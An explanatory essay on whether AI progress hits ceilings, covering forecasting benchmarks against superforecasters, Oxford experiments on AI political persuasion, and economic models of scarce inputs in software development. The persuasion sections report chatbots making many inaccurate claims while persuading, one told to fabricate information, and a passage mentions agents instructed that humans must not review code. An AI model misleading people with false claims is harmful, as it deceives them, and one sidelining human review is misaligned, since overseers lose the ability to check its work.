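Several papers have claimed that language models beat the best human forecasters on questions about past events. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, these claims are suspect because information about the answers can leak into such tests. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this by asking about future events. Its market questions come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. It generates its dataset questions automatically from records such as share prices and economic statistics.

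The benchmark compares AI systems with the general public and with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Forecasting skill varies a lot among people. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

AI systems passed the public first. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* remarked that, by ForecastBench's October 2025 update, almost every leading model from six months earlier beat the public's median forecast. Superforecasters stayed ahead longer. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* puts their Brier score on market questions in spring 2026 at about 0.039, against 0.059 for the best AI system.

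In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches at length for relevant news and then combines forecasts from several models. The institute tested whether each system could be as accurate as superforecasters, and got a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that an equally accurate system would do this badly by chance about 14% of the time. That is too often to conclude that the system is less accurate than superforecasters, but it doesn't show that they are equally accurate.

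Seventeen systems also ranked above superforecasters in early results on dataset questions. The institute considers these questions well suited to language models, because it helps to look up data and work out how often similar events have happened. Market questions more often require judgement about one-off events. Cassi AI's system was the first the institute named as ranking above the superforecasters' median on those questions.

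Superforecasters last took part in the comparison in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do against today's systems, and it concedes that this estimate gets less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that AI systems which keep improving are being compared with a fixed record of human performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. In another respect the comparison favours the humans, because it can set a single model against the median of many people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than one person's forecast.

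On the market questions, participants also receive the current market price, so they can do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked all 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August 2026. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none clearly beat it after adjustment for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their similar scores may partly reflect the price they both saw, and so be weaker evidence of how well either would forecast without it.

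Since March 2026, the institute has reported results on a scale where a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50% and one with perfect foresight scores 100%. Because some error is irreducible, the best attainable score is below 100%, but nobody knows how far below.

### Professionals against bots on the same questions

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of AI bots answer the same questions during the same season. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of them, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus formed the bot team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so a bot could not make the team through luck on the shared questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median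 of its members' forecasts.

Metaculus uses logarithms here instead of Brier scores. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' head-to-head score is

100 × ln(b / h)

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. A score of −20 means that the bots gave it a probability about 18% lower than the humans did. At −1.25 the difference is about 1%.

The intervals in this table come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, except the one for summer 2026, which follows from the published p-value of 0.935.

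| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The bots showed no clear improvement for a year, then nearly closed the gap with the professionals. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. In the summer results, published in December (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), the change since spring was too small to distinguish from chance.

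The best individual forecasters were still human. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer. Combining good bots seems to help, but adding weaker ones does not. A team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals in summer, whereas a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Metaculus also tests models with one standard prompt, which gives a rough check on whether general capability predicts forecasting skill. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came first with 11.3 points, the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6, and the older o3 scored 8.5. Their confidence intervals overlap, so general capability poorly predicts small differences in forecasting skill among recent models.

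The harness has become more important, or at least better harnesses have become more common. Metaculus's own simple bots took first and second place in early 2025, using o1 and then o3. By spring 2026, none reached the top ten. The winning bot ran several kinds of research in parallel and combined repeated forecasts, though Metaculus does not claim these features caused its success.

### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

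On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. In the spring Cup, two humans had finished ahead of the best AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

Telling the Future reports that on 20 August, shortly before the end, a bot called laertes led the best human by 660.6 points to 620.6, a modest lead of about 6%. The final margin may have been different.

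The opponents were hundreds of people who had chosen to enter, not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Metaculus (2026) calls the Cup its most popular human tournament and lets developers enter bots for comparison, but not for prizes. Metaculus averages scores over the time a question stays open, so reacting quickly to news improves a forecaster's score. A bot can check every question each hour for four months, which few hobbyists would do. Some of the AIs' advantage may therefore come from persistence rather than better judgement. Telling the Future compares results like these to exhibition matches.

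Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath from Texas, built the winning bot in under 150 hours, with a couple of thousand dollars of computing power and data. It beat entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. If so little work was enough to win, the general-purpose models it was built on probably supplied most of the skill, although luck also affects a single tournament.

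### Whether the prediction has failed

The results up to December 2026 are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people. In the closest comparison, professionals and bots are level. If people are near the limit, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving, but a system about to move far ahead would also have to reach human level first. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027, so the next few seasons should be more informative than the ones so far.

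Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks AI will level off near human accuracy. The study found that markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on films' box-office receipts. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that leagues deliberately make sports hard to predict, for instance by using salary caps to keep teams evenly matched, and that world events leave more room for skill. By his figures, sports markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's professionals beat it by 0.13.

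This shows that the limit in sport does not apply to politics, but it does not show how far the professionals are from the limit in politics. Their Brier score must be about 0.12, and we cannot tell from the score alone how much of that error is irreducible.

Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%. He makes three rough guesses at the ceiling, based on how much prediction markets improved on simple models, how far an elite forecasting team leads ordinary superforecasters, and how far chess engines lead grandmasters. He then imagines an event that will happen but that a market gives a 50% chance. The best possible AI would give it 54%, 56% or 62% on average, depending on the guess.

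Even the lowest of these is a bigger advantage than it sounds. If a well-calibrated AI said 64% on half of such questions and 36% on the other half, its forecasts for the events that happened would average 54%, and its Brier score would fall only from 0.25 to 0.23. Yet someone who bought the 64% contracts at 50 cents would make 28% on average before fees. Alexander admits that his numbers are largely guesswork, and the comparison with chess is particularly loose. But the numbers show how much depends on what "meaningfully" means, since a gain that is hard to see in the scores could be worth a lot to a trader.

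Some AI forecasters seem to beat the markets. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it was among the luckiest results and perhaps also among the most skilful. The company FutureSearch reports a steadier 6% gain since June on $100,000. Both gains could reflect faster trading as well as better forecasts, and neither is limited to the geopolitical events in the prediction.

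AI has a clearer advantage in cost and speed. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. AI could therefore make good forecasts far more common even if it never became more accurate than people. That would make forecasting much more useful without contradicting Narayanan and Kapoor.

Their mention of tools complicates any future test. Top human forecasters already use AI for research, and a forecaster at Mantic, another startup, treats his firm's system as a colleague. If human teams improve along with AI, the two may stay level even though unaided people fall far behind. A fair test would have to decide which tools still count as "simple".

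Short-term questions with definite answers are also the easiest to test. The Cup's horizon is four months, and AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test them properly over years. Policymakers often need conditional forecasts, such as how a new law would change the crime rate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts there thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

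Researchers could test the irreducible-error explanation more directly by giving successive models the same documents about future events. If forecasts stopped improving as models became more capable, the remaining error would probably be irreducible given those documents. If the same model then forecast better with more documents, the limit would have been missing information.

### Weather, where scientists can estimate the limit

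The atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a huge error in the forecast. Meteorologists can study this limit on forecasting directly by running a simulation of the atmosphere twice, with slightly different starting conditions, and measuring how fast the two runs drift apart.

Chaos alone does not set a fixed limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach. If errors double every two days, each halving of the error in the starting measurements adds two days of useful forecast, so precise enough measurements would allow a forecast of any length.

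In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. An error in a single thunderstorm doubles much sooner than one in a continent-sized storm system. If each halving of the error extended the forecast by only half as much as the previous one, the total gain would be 2 + 1 + ½ + … days, which never exceeds 4. Finer measurements would then bring forecasts closer to a fixed horizon but never past it. For daily weather, that horizon is usually estimated at about two weeks.

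Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged this estimate in 2025 using GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on past weather. They adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts for 2020 to match each forecast as closely as possible to the weather that followed. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days. Vonich and Hakim concluded that accurate enough starting conditions would allow useful forecasts well past two weeks.

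Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments relied on knowing the later weather. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to another machine-learning model, its error fell by at most 21%, so much of the original gain may have come from cancelling GraphCast's mistakes. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that a model of this kind did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors on which Lorenz's limit depends, so such models could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

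Researchers have no equations for elections or wars that they could run twice from slightly different starting points, so their only evidence about how predictable these events are comes from forecasters' scores. If those scores stop improving, it could mean that the events cannot be predicted any better or that every forecaster lacks the same information.

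## Political persuasion: a plateau by model size, then further gains

Narayanan and Kapoor extend their prediction about forecasting to one kind of persuasion, getting people to act against their own self-interest. Researchers can measure an argument's persuasive effect with a randomised experiment that compares the average opinion of people who received the argument with that of people who did not. Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford led three large studies of this kind between 2024 and 2026. The first suggested that making models larger would soon stop making them more persuasive, but the next two found substantial gains from other changes.

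### One message from 24 models

For *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 25,982 US adults in April and May 2024. Each participant rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, one of ten policy proposals, such as abolishing the electoral college or tightening the border. Most had first read a message of about 200 words in favour of the proposal, written by one of 24 language models. A small group read a message by human researchers, and a control group read nothing.

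The 22 open models ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers trained them all on the same 10,000 instruction-following examples, so that differences in later training would not obscure the effect of size. They also tested GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret, and assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

The fitted curve was

effect = a + 1.26 ln(N)

where N is the number of parameters and a is a constant. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Each tenfold increase in size added 1.26 × ln(10), or 2.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 4.3. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters therefore gains 2.9 points, and gaining another 2.9 takes 700 billion. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

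The evidence for a plateau comes from a log-logistic curve, which levels off, whereas a logarithmic curve keeps rising with diminishing returns. The log-logistic curve fitted slightly better, with an average error of 1.40 in predicting models left out of the fit, compared with 1.47 for the logarithmic curve. Under the log-logistic curve, a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. Under the logarithmic curve, the gain would be 5.8 points.

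The 2024 preprint reporting this result, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, predicted an "imminent ceiling" for single messages. The researchers were more cautious in the published paper, where they dropped "law" from the title and wrote that models may soon reach an effective ceiling.

### Task completion

To find out why larger models were more persuasive, the researchers gave each message a task completion score from 0 to 3, with one point each for readable English, staying on topic and arguing for the correct side. Models that averaged 2 or less were not persuasive, while persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not predict how persuasive a model was. Once the researchers controlled for task completion, model size no longer had a significant effect.

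If this explanation is right, the gains from size must eventually stop. Suppose a message moves readers by 10 points if it completes the task and by 0 if it doesn't. A model that completes the task half the time has an average effect of 5 points, one that completes it 90% of the time has an effect of 9, and one that always completes it has an effect of 10. A larger model would do no better, because there are no failures left to remove. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect task completion scores.

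The explanation also requires that, among coherent messages that argue the assigned side, those from larger models are no more persuasive than those from smaller ones. The evidence for this is weak. The researchers did not plan the analysis in advance, and they warn that task completion may simply accompany some other quality they did not measure. They also had only two models at the top of the size range and did not train any model to persuade.

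### From messages to conversations

In the second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants gave their opinions before and after. The researchers varied the models' size, instructions and post-training, which is the training a model receives after learning to predict text.

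| Change | Gain in persuasion, points |
|---|---:|
| Ten times the computing power for initial training | 1.6 |
| Conversation instead of one message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| Conversation instead of one message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
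| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are thought to be much larger. Based on the fitted trend, gaining 3.5 points through scale alone would take about 160 times as much computing power.

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concludes that very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

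The same method added only about 0.6 points to the commercial models, so the gains in the table cannot be added together. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested.

These figures are not directly comparable with those from the 2024 experiment, which used different issues in a different country. The comparison of messages with conversations is more reliable because it used the same models in the same experiment. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages on controversial US issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The advantage of conversation may therefore depend on the experiment's design.

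### The cost in accuracy

Models were most persuasive when they gave participants a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Telling models to provide facts and evidence worked better than telling them to use storytelling or other techniques from persuasion research, and some of those techniques worked worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

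When models gave more information, it was often less accurate. Across the study, an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals judged 81% of claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and almost 30% of these were inaccurate.

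False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Models may simply make more mistakes when they have to produce many claims.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert persuaders in conversation, which neither study above did. Its four experiments included 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policies with a human or an AI, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

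| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Even so, the researchers found no debater who was more persuasive than the AI average.

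For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI. It also showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by about one point, an increase that could be due to chance.

Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed made much more difference. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limit, the AI's claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6 points). The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much information it can deliver, not from making better use of each sentence.

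The experiment may have exaggerated this advantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human messages, and they prevented persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. Outside the experiment, a campaigner could paste in prepared answers and work faster.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

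This is a ratio of about 3.2, although the preprint's original abstract described it as "nearly 3x". The ratio is imprecise because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more precise, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

Most of the effect on opinion faded. In September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

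All the participants were volunteers in paid online surveys, talking by text to strangers. The results may not hold for people who would never choose such a conversation, or for persuasion in person or between friends. Experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people tested.

### Acting against one's own interest

These results count against the broad claim that AI cannot outperform trained people at persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is narrower and covers only persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Changing one's mind about a policy is not an act and need not harm anyone. A donation costs money, but someone who cares about children's welfare may be glad to have made it. At most, the experiment shows that AI can persuade people to give up a few pence for a cause they may already support.

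None of these experiments tried to persuade participants to do something clearly bad for them, such as handing their savings to a fraudster, and people might resist much harder when they have a lot to lose. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be unrelated, so success in changing opinions is a poor guide to success in changing behaviour.

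Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05), which suggests that people's defences may be weak. However, the participants had little at stake, and people might check claims more carefully before spending a large sum.

As with forecasting, the prediction applies especially to teams with simple tools. The debaters and canvassers worked alone and could not use AI to write their messages. A campaign team with a library of prepared facts might close much of the gap, since the AI's lead disappeared when it was limited to human speed.

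Researchers could not ethically persuade people to ruin themselves, but they could test a mild version of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. For example, they could offer participants a choice between £2 and £1, with no charity or other benefit tied to the £1, and ask trained humans and AI systems to argue for the smaller sum. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the social consequences of experimenting on people limit how fast AI can learn. Those consequences also make the serious version of their prediction hard to test.

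### A plateau along one axis

The 2024 experiment measured how persuasion changes with model size when the method is always a single message. If the average change in opinion levels off as models get larger, that is a plateau for that method. The task ceiling is the largest average change that any combination of model size and method can produce, so it is at least as high as the plateau and can be much higher.

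The later experiments changed the method and found further gains, so the plateau for single messages was not a limit on persuasion in general. These gains don't contradict the first result, since a campaign that can send only one short leaflet may still gain little from a larger model.

The gains from adding more information may also level off. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments of 2026, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained the AI about 4 points, so gaining another 4 points would take about 114 claims. At the AI's usual number of words per claim, participants would have to read about 400 words a minute for the whole 14-minute conversation, which is faster than most people read, and still find time to reply. The reader's attention would then be the limit, and a more intelligent persuader could get past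 it only by making better use of each claim or by finding another method.

One such method is to talk to the same person repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effects.

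## An economic model: output when other inputs are scarce

Readers' attention is one of several scarce inputs that can limit what AI achieves. Economists have a standard formula for how output depends on two inputs, including when one is plentiful and the other scarce. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu apply it to AI and the whole economy in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a working paper the Brookings Institution published in November 2025.

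They argue that intelligence "saturates", meaning that each addition of intelligence raises output by less than the last if physical inputs stay the same. In *Intelligence saturation*, a blog post about the paper, Kording gives the example of a baseball batter. A smarter brain would predict the ball's path better, but the batter's arms would be no faster.

### The production function

Kording and Marinescu divide the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers work that people can do remotely, such as writing or analysis. The physical sector covers work that someone or something has to do on the spot, including surgery and classroom teaching, even though both take a lot of thought. Total output is

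Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here P is what the physical sector produces, I is what the intelligence sector produces, and τ is the weight of the physical sector, between 0 and 1. The number ρ, which is always below 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution:

σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far firms switch between inputs when relative prices change. If intelligence becomes ten times cheaper relative to physical input, a cost-minimising firm will use 10^σ times as much intelligence per unit of physical input. That is about 3.2 times as much when σ is ½ and 100 times when σ is 2. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

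Take a drug company with a fixed amount of laboratory space, so that P = 1, and give both inputs equal weight. If σ is ½, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 2PI / (P + I)

If σ is 2, then ρ is ½ and the formula becomes Y = (½√P + ½√I)². The two cases start at the same point and soon separate:

| Intelligence | Output when σ = ½ | Output when σ = 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.3 |
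| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 266 |

With complements, output never exceeds 2, however much intelligence the company adds. At I = 10, a small increase in laboratory space raises output 100 times as much as an equal increase in intelligence. With substitutes, output has no upper limit, because clever designs can replace laboratory work.

In the model, intelligence can grow without limit. Output is limited to 2 only while physical input is fixed, and a second laboratory of the same size would raise that limit to 4. US capital input grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. If physical input grew at that rate, it would double in about 21 years, and so would the limit on output.

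### How far away the ceiling is

When σ is below 1, the highest possible output is τ^(1/ρ) × P. Small changes in σ cause very large changes in this maximum. The table shows the maximum for P = 1. For comparison, output is 1 when intelligence is also 1.

| σ | Ceiling with equal weights | Ceiling with a physical weight of 0.2 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 11 |
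| 0.9 | 512 | about 2 million |
| 1 or more | none | none |

Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of σ = 0.6 and a physical weight of 0.2 in their main simulation, so output could grow at most about elevenfold. They also try values of σ from 0.5 to 0.9. At 0.9, the ceiling has little practical effect, since a thousandfold increase in intelligence would raise output about 150-fold and still leave it far below the limit. Knowing that returns to intelligence are bounded is therefore of little use without an estimate of the elasticity.

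Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that nobody has directly measured how easily intelligence and physical inputs can replace each other. They borrow the value of 0.6 from estimates of how easily US manufacturers replace labour with capital, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour the intelligence input. The analogy is loose because factory workers also do physical work. Kording and Marinescu did not estimate the weight of 0.2 but chose it, along with another weight, to illustrate a rise and fall in wages.

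That rise and fall appears when the simulation holds the amount of AI fixed and automates more and more intelligence tasks. Wages first rise because cheap intelligence makes the remaining workers more productive, then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. If AI capital instead doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off.

The paper also cites historical evidence for saturation. The number of researchers has grown while the productivity of research has fallen by 8% to 10% a year. Computers and communications technology added no more than one percentage point to annual growth at their peak, although computing power doubled about every two years. According to a survey from late 2024, generative AI saved the US workforce 1.4% of its working time. This evidence fits the model, but it has other explanations. Scientists may have made the easiest discoveries first, and firms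 can take years to reorganise around a new technology. The 2024 survey came before agents that could finish hours of work on their own.

### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had raised the same question a year earlier in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but thinks its effect will "eventually be limited by non-intelligence factors". He lists five:

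- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Some questions need data that nobody has. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better.
- People impose constraints through laws, clinical trial rules and reluctance to change their habits.
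- Physical laws put some things out of reach, such as travelling faster than light.

Laboratory time, data and official permission are scarce inputs in Kording and Marinescu's sense, because a society can supply more of them. Chaos and the laws of physics are other kinds of limit. Chaos causes the irreducible error that limits weather forecasts, and the laws of physics create task ceilings like the one in chess.

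Amodei adds that intelligence may help loosen limits that are firm in the short run, though it would not change the laws of physics. AI might help scientists learn from cell cultures what they now learn from live animals, build instruments that collect the missing data, or design faster clinical trials.

Despite these limits, he thinks powerful AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold and deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, according to extracts on the website AI for Less Suffering. A reader on the forum LessWrong thought this estimate was too cautious and doubted that anyone could be confident there was no way to speed up or get around the bottlenecks.

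### More code, but few more releases

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because each stage of the work leaves a record. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, "sync" agents write code under the developer's supervision, and "async" agents work on a task alone.

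The gains shrink at almost every step towards a finished product. Adding up the effects of all three kinds of tool gives these multiples of earlier activity:

| Stage | Activity after adoption |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

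Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. These totals exaggerate the contrast slightly, because async agents could add commits but not release software themselves, so the study counts no releases for them. For a fairer comparison, sync agents alone increased commits by 109% and releases by 20%. Lines of code are a poor measure, since agents tend to write longer code than people.

Developers might also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period. To limit this problem, Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They ran the same test on two products without AI. Commits settled at 23% above their earlier level for one and showed no lasting rise for the other, so busy periods can explain only a small part of the 109%.

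Demirer and colleagues then fitted a chain of production functions to the results. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with new human effort, such as reviewing code or preparing a release. The shrinking gains correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. If the two had equal weight at a given stage, unlimited code from the previous stage could raise that stage's output by only 26%.

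The number of new apps has grown in several of the four marketplaces the researchers studied, including Apple's App Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, in which case users' attention would be another scarce input.

### Review as the bottleneck

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one of these bottlenecks at a mid-sized software firm, using the records of 802 developers. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper compares developers with colleagues in the same month and attributes a rise of about 1.5 times to AI, although developers chose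 when to adopt it.

The number of people reviewing code did not keep up:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Active reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests reviewed by a human | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, only slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers. Careful review per person therefore hardly changed, as expected of a scarce input. The firm still tripled its volume because AI took over much of the checking and people approved more changes without comment.

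So the firm found a partial substitute for the scarce input, but its quality is less clear. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He et al. caution that this measure misses hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Automated tests had the same weakness in METR's study, where maintainers rejected many of the patches that passed.

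The firm was also an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. AI adoption raised the number of pull requests by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the increase was only about 12%, which could be due to chance.

Developers disagree about the role of human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the obstacle to faster development and another that wants people to stay accountable at every step. The company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review code.

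The two software studies also give different accounts of why the gains grew over time. Demirer and colleagues found that commits by developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch rose sharply once Claude Opus 4.5 came out. They credit better models more than practice. The other study, by He and colleagues, found that output rose with each developer's accumulated use, but could not isolate the effect of new models. When they tested an invented release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. More capable models probably help people write more code, but neither study shows how much of the increase in software releases they caused.

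### Getting around a scarce input

Neither study measures the elasticity in Kording and Marinescu's model. Reviewing code is remote work, so it belongs to their intelligence sector, where they assume that tasks substitute easily for one another, with an elasticity of 2.2. Demirer and colleagues found strong complementarity between AI and human effort within that sector. This suggests that bottlenecks in intelligence work can limit output well before a shortage of laboratories or machines does. Such bottlenecks may be temporary, because in Demirer and colleagues' model, a stage that AI can handle without human review stops holding back the rest.

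AI might also ease physical bottlenecks by making robots more useful, but Kording and Marinescu expect this to be slow. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, while the price of a given amount of AI-generated text halves roughly every six months. A reader of Kording's post replied that lack of intelligence may be the main limit on robots, in which case better AI would speed up the physical sector too. A commenter on *Machines of Loving Grace* thought humanlike robots could make experiments at least ten times faster. That may be true of handling samples, but robots would not make cells divide faster.

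If machines took over much physical work, Kording and Marinescu would redraw the line between the sectors, with tasks that only humans can do on one side and everything else on the other. The same formula would apply, but the scarce input would be human labour instead of physical capacity. Output would have a ceiling only as long as such tasks remained and nothing else could replace them.

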